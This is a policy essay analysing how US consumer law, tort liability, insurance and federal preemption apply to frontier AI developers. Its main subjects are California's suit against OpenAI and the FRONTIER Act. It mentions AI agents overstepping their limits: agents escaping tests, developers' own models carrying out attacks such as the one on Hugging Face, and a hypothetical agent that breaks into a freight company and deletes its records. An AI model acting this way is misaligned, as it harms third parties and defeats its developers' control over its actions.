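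The FTC usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for an unfair or deceptive practice unless the company has violated an existing rule or order. The agency therefore often negotiates a settlement that lasts 20 years, requires regular outside assessments and exposes the company to large penalties if it breaks the terms. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A similar order could give the government two decades of access to a developer's security practices, but it might not impose a serious financial cost until the second major failure.

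Political influence over the FTC is a greater concern now that the president can fire its commissioners at will. Anthropic has been in open conflict with the administration, so it may suspect that the agency has motives beyond consumer protection. There is no public evidence that this investigation is retaliation, and the FTC has demanded testimony from people at several companies. But a confidential investigation can cost a company money and take up its managers' time even if the agency never files a case. Courts review the agency's reasons only at certain points, such as when a company fights a subpoena.

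### Many states at once

A state that finds one of these cases too expensive can join with others. Attorneys general often share documents and experts and negotiate one settlement, although each state keeps the right to sue alone. The model is the 1998 tobacco agreement, in which 46 states secured about $206 billion over 25 years and limits on cigarette advertising that no federal law had imposed. Even this success took more than four years from the first state lawsuit, which Mississippi filed in 1994.

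By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users, not over escaped agents. Florida sued first, on June 1. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten counts against OpenAI companies and Altman personally, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office claimed both unfair and deceptive practices and public nuisance, as California did five months later. Florida's attorney general is a Republican and California's, Rob Bonta, is a Democrat, which makes it harder for OpenAI to dismiss the cases as partisan.

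States have also jointly pressured developers without suing. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in September on a joint letter to OpenAI from Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, who were then reviewing its restructuring. Much larger coalitions are possible when officials agree on the harm. The California Attorney General's Office has described a bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general that supported warning labels on social media. Officials can unite more easily over harm to children than over the isolation of a research network. California's case appeared to be the first by a state over the Hugging Face attack.

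### Rules made one case at a time

General consumer and nuisance laws have a clear advantage over the disclosure laws because they can reach conduct that no one listed in advance. SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, but that did not prevent Bonta from investigating and suing. He did not need to show that a model had reached a computing threshold or wait for the legislature to correct its definition of an incident. An attorney general can also examine private tests and compare them with public promises, which outsiders could not do in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

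The main weakness is that officials usually act after something has gone wrong. Bonta sued nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, which is fast for a case this complicated but would be too slow to contain a similar attack. Fear of a lawsuit may make a developer more careful beforehand, but the developer needs to know what the law expects, and "unfair" gives an engineer little guidance on how to build a test environment. Each new case would clarify the standard a little, but only after another incident.

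Attorneys general could reduce that delay by publishing guidance on the precautions they consider reasonable and hiring technical staff before the next investigation. They could also offer more lenient treatment to companies that report failures promptly and repair them, which would partly answer OpenAI's complaint that it is being penalized for its candor. These steps would need money but no new legislation. However, the guidance would not bind judges, and even a strict settlement with OpenAI would not bind other companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, which have all disclosed similar attacks by their own models.

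## Liability and insurance

The prospect of paying damages can change how every developer behaves, including those that no state has sued. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents have a 10% chance each year of escaping a test and doing $20 million in damage to strangers. If the company pays for the damage, escapes cost it $2 million a year on average, so it gains by spending $1 million a year on monitoring that prevents them. If the strangers bear the loss instead, the monitoring only costs the company money.

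The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on who pays when an agent goes rogue, or on how careful a developer has to be.

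### What an injured stranger has to prove

Suppose an AI agent doing a programming job for a customer breaks into a freight company's computers and deletes the shipping records. The freight company has never dealt with the customer or the agent's developer.

The freight company would probably sue for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care (a legal obligation to be reasonably careful), broke that duty, and thereby caused the damage. Judge Learned Hand gave a famous test of reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

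B < P × L

If the agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $3 million in damage, the expected harm was $3,000, so skipping a $500 check would be negligent but skipping a $10,000 one would not. In practice the freight company would struggle to prove any of these numbers, because most of the evidence is in the developer's files.

Negligence law also often denies compensation for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a gas leak could not sue in negligence for lost income, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property, so the freight company might recover little or nothing.

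Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but have not settled whether running a powerful AI agent is one. Manufacturers are also strictly liable for defective products, though the victim must prove the defect. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a case in which a court let a product liability claim against Character.AI, a chatbot company, proceed without deciding whether the company was liable.

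The main federal hacking law would be of little use because it requires proof of intent. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, as warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His warning is more convincing for computer crime than for negligence, which does not require intent. It is also unclear how a court would divide the blame between the developer and the customer who gave the agent its instructions.

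### Harm larger than the company

Any of these rules can fail when the possible harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected loss to society is $5 billion, so a $1 billion safeguard that removes the risk is worth buying. But a developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion, and it will not spend $1 billion on the safeguard.

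The company would be negligent under Hand's test, since the safeguard's $1 billion cost is less than the $5 billion in expected harm it would prevent. Strict liability would not change the company's decision either, because it would increase what the company owes without increasing what it can pay. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the company had more than $100 billion at stake.

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay the damages it owes. The California utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 when it faced about $30 billion in claims from wildfires that its equipment had started. The trust set up for the victims has paid roughly 70% of what it judged they were owed. Some AI developers are worth far more than $50 billion, so it would take greater harm to make them judgment-proof. However, a developer's value would fall quickly if its model caused a disaster.

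### Compulsory insurance and what insurers will cover

One remedy is to require developers to insure against harms they could not pay for themselves. If a developer had to carry $200 billion of cover against a 1% risk, an insurer would charge at least $2 billion. If a $1 billion safeguard reduced that premium to almost nothing, the developer would save about $2 billion in premiums by installing it.

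*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends mandatory insurance. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and even lobby for stricter regulation. There is some precedent for this. In 1866, when boiler explosions were common, the Hartford Steam Boiler company began inspecting the boilers it insured.

That company, now called HSB and owned by the reinsurer Munich Re, is among the insurers that have started selling cover specifically for AI, according to *Acting with AI* (2026). The paper also warns of moral hazard, the tendency to be less careful when someone else will pay. Compulsory insurance could make a developer more careless if the insurer can't check its safeguards.

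*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI losses seen so far, but that catastrophic risks were "another story". Some insurers have been reducing cover even for ordinary losses. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, which is 0.06% of the harm in the example.

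A $200 billion policy may be impossible to buy at any price. A full payout would exceed the roughly $140 billion that insurers lost to natural disasters worldwide in 2024. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to help them estimate the odds, and one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. A law could require less cover, but in the example any requirement below $100 billion would be too low to make the safeguard worth buying.

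### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil has proposed making developers pay extra for small harms that suggest a much larger one could have happened. A developer can afford to pay after a near miss, so the threat of having to pay affects its behavior even if it could never pay for the catastrophe.

Suppose the same model also has a 10% chance of a near miss that does $100 million in damage, and that the safeguard would prevent this too. The developer already expects to lose $0.5 billion from a catastrophe, which is half the safeguard's $1 billion cost. A court would have to add about $5 billion in punitive damages after a near miss to make the safeguard worthwhile, since a 10% chance of paying $5 billion adds the other $0.5 billion in expected losses.

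That award would be 50 times the actual damage. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times a victim's compensation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises this due process problem. It also says the awards probably would not make developers much more careful, because juries would have to guess how closely each incident was related to a catastrophe. The proposal would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, which governments most need to hear about. The paper recommends instead that the government insure the largest risks and charge each developer according to the danger it creates. To set those charges, the government would need the kind of expert staff that CAISI lacks.

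### A pool like the one for nuclear power

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's roughly 95 reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The total is around $16 billion. Above that amount, the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides what to do.

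Trout proposes similar liability for AI developers. It would be limited by a cap, so developers would know the most they could lose. It would also be strict, meaning it would not depend on fault, and exclusive to the developer, so victims would know whom to sue.

But the cap has to be high. If five developers each owed at most $10 billion, the pool would hold $50 billion, a tenth of the harm in the example. The dangerous developer's own expected loss would fall from $0.5 billion to $0.1 billion, so it would have less reason to be careful. The other four would have a reason to watch it, but the five together would still expect to lose only $0.5 billion, half the cost of the safeguard. The cap would have to exceed $20 billion per developer before the group gained by paying for the safeguard.

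Nuclear operators started inspecting one another's plants through a joint institute only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Claims and legal costs from that accident came to about $71 million, so the insurance pool has never had to cover very large claims. The Fukushima accident, including cleanup, has cost Japan well over $100 billion, several times the American liability limit.

The act is still a rare example of Congress creating a compensation system before it was needed, in this case 22 years before. When insurers stopped covering terrorism after September 11, 2001, Congress took 14 months to pass a federal backstop.

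### Liability rules before Congress

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would help the freight company a great deal, because the developer would be liable even if nobody intended the break-in. The bill's sponsors have also mentioned civil penalties, but unlike damages, these normally go to the government rather than the victim.

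The Senate draft reported in September 2026 would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design the models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating the draft with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published a text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue under the duty or only the government could enforce it.

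Two narrower proposals followed in the autumn. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Rep. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). An older bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

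The advocacy group Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model state bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also allow class actions and prohibit developers from forcing victims into private arbitration.

| Proposal | When the developer would be liable | Whether the freight company could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | It did not design its models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Probably not, because the harm is too small |
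| Hawley–Murphy bill | It did not put reasonable limits on its models' hacking abilities | Yes, if it proved the limits were unreasonable |
| CLAIM Act draft | Its agent caused harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Probably |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Its model took an unintended action against a third party | Probably |
| AI LEAD Act | The product had a defect or lacked an adequate warning | Perhaps, if it proved the defect |
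| Future of Life Institute model bill | Its frontier model caused catastrophic harm | No, because the harm is too small |

The RISE Act of 2025, as published on congress.wiki, offers developers immunity from some lawsuits over their products' errors if they meet conditions that include publishing technical documentation.

Critics of strict liability say it would inhibit innovation, but according to a LawAI commentary, it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That answer is incomplete because developers do not collect all the benefits they create. If a model produced $10 billion in benefits and $2 billion in harm, but its developer earned only $1 billion from it, strict liability would keep a valuable model off the market. This problem matters less when careless testing harms strangers. If the developer failed to take reasonable care, it is hard to justify leaving the loss with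 an innocent bystander, according to an argument published in Hyperdimensional.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

Courts award damages after an injury, so some opponents of frontier AI want a court to act before one happens. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

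Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs list five practices they consider unlawful, including developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. They rely on section 17200, the unfair competition law that California used against OpenAI four days later. Their complaint quotes the companies' own executives on the dangers, which makes it harder for the defendants to call the risk imaginary.

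Since 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike the state, have been able to sue under section 17200 only if the practice cost them money or property. The nonprofits might meet this condition, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can count staff time it diverted to counter a harmful practice. But no statute forbids building superintelligence, so they also have to show that the companies are breaking some other law. Even then, a judge would probably order the companies to stop the violation rather than halt the whole industry. The case could still produce evidence about how the companies manage risk, but it could also lead executives to say less about danger in public.

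### Courts after the harm, regulators before it

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in 1984, and for AI, some of his main considerations favor liability while others favor regulation. Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, which is usually true of AI developers. A court can also examine what happened instead of having to forecast what a model will do. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit, and both are likely in a catastrophe. If someone used a model to design a pathogen, for example, investigators might never learn which model it was.

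Money cannot compensate the dead, and survivors would have to wait years for a judgment. US transportation officials value preventing one death at about $13 million. By that measure, a pandemic that killed a million people would do $13 trillion in harm, far more than any developer could pay.

Liability is therefore most useful for smaller harms, such as the freight company's, though it may also reduce larger ones if the same weak containment causes both. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) considers lawsuits, immunity for developers that adopt safeguards, and no-fault compensation, which could help victims who cannot wait. The United States has run a no-fault fund for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, paid for by a tax on each dose. Even a no-fault fund has to establish that an AI agent caused the injury, which may be impossible unless the developer was already keeping records of what its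 agents did.

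## Federal law against state law

California, New York and Illinois wrote most of the American law that applies specifically to frontier developers, and Congress could preempt all of it with a single clause. Attorneys general would probably lose less, because their lawsuits rely on general laws that most federal proposals leave in place. Assessing a preemption clause therefore requires checking its effect on both the disclosure laws and ordinary consumer and nuisance law.

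### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within seven days. New York's deadline is 72 hours. If the federal deadline were a floor, New York could keep its stricter one, and the seven-day deadline would apply in states with no rule. If it were a ceiling, companies would have seven days everywhere, including New York. A moratorium would suspend New York's deadline without replacing it.

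The Center for American Progress (2025) cites the Clean Air Act as a model of a floor because it sets a national baseline and lets states go further. For new cars, however, only California may set its own emission standards, and it needs federal permission. Other states may copy California's standards, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules.

Courts sometimes have to decide whether Congress meant to displace state law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption*, the Supreme Court has at times presumed that Congress did not, unless displacement was its "clear and manifest purpose". The presumption helps states most when a federal statute covers a subject without mentioning state law. If the statute has an express preemption clause, the outcome depends heavily on the clause's exact words.

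### The moratorium of 2025

The House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into its 2025 budget bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) explains that it would have barred states from enforcing rules on AI or automated decisions, with exceptions for generally applicable laws and a few other cases. Hung (2026) uses a Portland ordinance to show that cities would also have lost their say in regulating AI. The Senate Commerce Committee proposed a softer version, which would have withheld federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI.

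When the Senate struck the moratorium in July 2025, no state had a disclosure law for frontier models. California enacted SB 53 less than three months later. Under the House version of the moratorium, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035, and New York and Illinois would have had little reason to copy it. Attorneys general would have kept their general consumer protection powers, at least in principle.

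### Pressure without a statute

President Trump next tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In November 2025 he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. According to DC Journal, it required the Commerce Department to publish a review of state laws that conflict with national policy.

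The order could not repeal any state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law is unlawful, for instance because it burdens interstate commerce. The commerce argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

The main test case ended without a ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a milder law based on notices. Colorado had already postponed the act once, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

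The threat of losing funding also had an effect. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee legislators gutted a frontier model bill after the White House intervened, and that a Missouri liability bill ran into trouble because the state stood to lose $900 million in broadband funding. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* also describes direct political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah. The pressure had less effect on Democratic states. New York finished revising its RAISE Act three months after the order, and the governor of Illinois signed that state's law in July.

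That same month the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's original act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC is right about Colorado, its theory would be hard to apply to SB 53, which regulates what companies publish about risk, not their models' outputs.

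None of this directly limited attorneys general's use of general consumer law. A White House framework of March 2026 might have done so if Congress had adopted it. According to Biometric Update, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" in the framework and asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. The framework would have kept general child-protection laws. A state could still have sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because the company's own agents carried it out, but it would have been harder to sue the company over a customer's use of ChatGPT to commit fraud.

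### Preemption in exchange for federal duties

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, was the first of these attempts at preemption to offer substantial federal rules in return. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office saying that the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would be "federalized". The states would have lost those laws, but their attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that with several enforcers, "the federal government isn't a single point of failure".

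The draft exempted generally applicable laws, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, and rules on how companies deploy AI, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. But the line between developing a model and deploying it is hard to draw. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected judges to look at a state law's practical effect rather than its wording. His main precedent is a Supreme Court case that struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court found that the sales ban in effect did so. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state rule on chatbots for children if companies could obey it only by training their models differently.

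Bullock worried less about preemption blocking existing state laws than about it blocking those that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when models will be more dangerous and stricter rules may be politically possible. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption.

The sponsors did narrow it. Their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The text from the Office of Rep. Trahan still has several problems for states:

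- The preemption never expires, whereas the June version would have lasted three years.
- It has no delayed start. State laws would give way when the bill became law, while the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks.
- The clause on incident reports applies to any company that builds an AI model, but the federal reporting duty covers only frontier developers. Read literally, it would stop a state from requiring reports from a developer just below the computing threshold. A judge might read it more narrowly, because its heading refers to "frontier AI".
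- California could argue that SB 53 is not a "new" obligation, since it is already in force. But the summary from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53 as one of the clause's targets.

The July bill keeps generally applicable laws that "do not target" AI developers, so California could continue its case against OpenAI, but the remedy would be less certain. If a judge ordered outside monitoring and reports to the state, OpenAI could argue that the order imposed audit and reporting duties that only federal law may impose. California would reply that the judge was enforcing an old law that applies to every business. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means. His example is a Tennessee law that prohibits copying a singer's voice by any technology. The law does not single out AI, but legislators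 clearly passed it because of AI.

State attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties. Under the bill's verification rules, however, a state may not sue over a violation while the US attorney general has a case pending on it, and a state that sued first must pause its case. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore delay state suits by filing its own case and pursuing it slowly. The bill also overrides state injury law in one respect. If a licensed verification organization approved a model that then caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the organization only in federal court, and only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

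Two other proposals from the autumn are harder to assess. The Senate negotiations that LaCasse (2026) describes had produced no public text by September, so outsiders could not tell what would happen to state laws. Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden some state laws. The company told The Next Web that it would rewrite the wording, which it called "not precise enough".

By December, all three leading proposals (the revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE) allowed stronger state laws to stand. Trahan's November summary calls this "floor preemption", meaning that federal law overrides only state laws that are less protective.

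| Version | State disclosure laws | Attorneys general's general consumer powers |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years, with no federal replacement | Kept |
| Senate committee version, 2025 | Allowed, but the state could lose broadband money | Not the target |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Still valid, but exposed to lawsuits and loss of funds | Unchanged |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Replaced by federal duties for three years | Kept, with disputes over what counts as general |
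| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Replaced by federal duties permanently | Kept, but orders for audits or reports open to challenge |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Some state laws overridden; wording to be revised | Unclear until the revision |
| FRONTIER (revised), MONITOR and SAFE, December 2026 | Stronger laws survive | Probably unchanged |

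### The case for one national rule

In a Cato Institute post, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law will help consumers and industry only if it sets uniform rules and preempts state law. Based on experience with earlier digital technologies, he calls a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Scott Peters, a Democratic representative, shares this concern. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, he praised the July bill for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

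So far the three states' laws are similar. They share most of their definitions, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets all their ordinary deadlines. But if all 50 states passed slightly different laws, and complying with each cost a developer $1 million a year, the total would be $50 million. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company taking in $68 billion, but 10% for one taking in $500 million, which is roughly where the states' heavier duties begin. States could also impose conflicting duties. For example, one could require developers to publish details of their safeguards while another prohibited it for security reasons.

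The concern about one state governing the whole country is more serious. Developers normally sell the same model everywhere, so a California rule on training also affects people in Ohio, who cannot vote in California. The strongest example is the emergency shutdown power that California's government proposed in November. If one state ordered a model offline, everyone might lose access to it, including federal agencies that depend on it, much as American customers lost access under the June export order. Congress has good reason to reserve that decision for the federal government, but much less reason to ban disclosure laws, because publishing a safety framework for Californians takes nothing away from people in Ohio.

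Bullock also makes a practical argument for federal rules: states lack the staff and legal powers to run a complicated program. Illinois will require audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards for them, and companies will pay their own auditors. Bullock says that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for both audits and frameworks. This is a good reason to create federal duties, but not necessarily to abolish the state ones.

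### The case for state freedom

States acted while Congress did not. CSIS describes them as laboratories that tried a range of approaches and passed the modest ones. Congress then borrowed from the state laws, and Bullock notes that parts of the June draft copied SB 53 almost word for word. If Congress had passed a ceiling on state rules in 2025, it would have prevented the experiments that later federal bills drew on.

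States also provide a fallback if a federal agency does its job badly. Suppose Congress passed the July bill and a Commerce secretary hostile to regulation wrote very weak minimum requirements, or left the new office without staff. If federal law were a ceiling, California could not make up for this with stricter rules of its own, even after a disaster. Joint enforcement would not help much, since a state can only enforce the federal rules that exist. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preempting state laws would be a "generational mistake".

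Twenty organizations asked the Senate for strong minimum federal standards that states could exceed, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) on September 16. The groups ranged from Public Citizen to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They objected to eliminating strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". That exchange would be especially bad if the federal standards also arrived late, as they could under the July bill.

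A federal floor does little to reduce compliance costs, since states can keep adding requirements. Someone also has to decide which state laws are "more protective". A 72-hour deadline is stricter than a seven-day one, but it is harder to compare an annual audit by a firm the developer chose with continuous checks by a federally licensed one. Unless Congress gives that decision to an agency, judges will make it case by case, and companies may not know for years which rules apply.

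Congress could meet much of the case for uniformity without a general ban on stricter state laws. It could reserve shutdown orders for the federal government and let states require disclosure. If it wanted a single disclosure rule, it could keep each state law in force until the federal agency had issued standards and had the staff to enforce them. It could also give the preemption an expiry date. Winter and Bullock similarly advise against displacing state laws before deciding what should replace them.

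Jung argues that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise, and the November elections made that clearer. The new Democratic majorities will still need the signature of President Trump, who has spent a year trying to stop state AI laws. The floor in the December proposals is therefore an opening position, and Trump may demand at least a partial ceiling in return for signing. If the two sides cannot agree, the state laws will stay in force.
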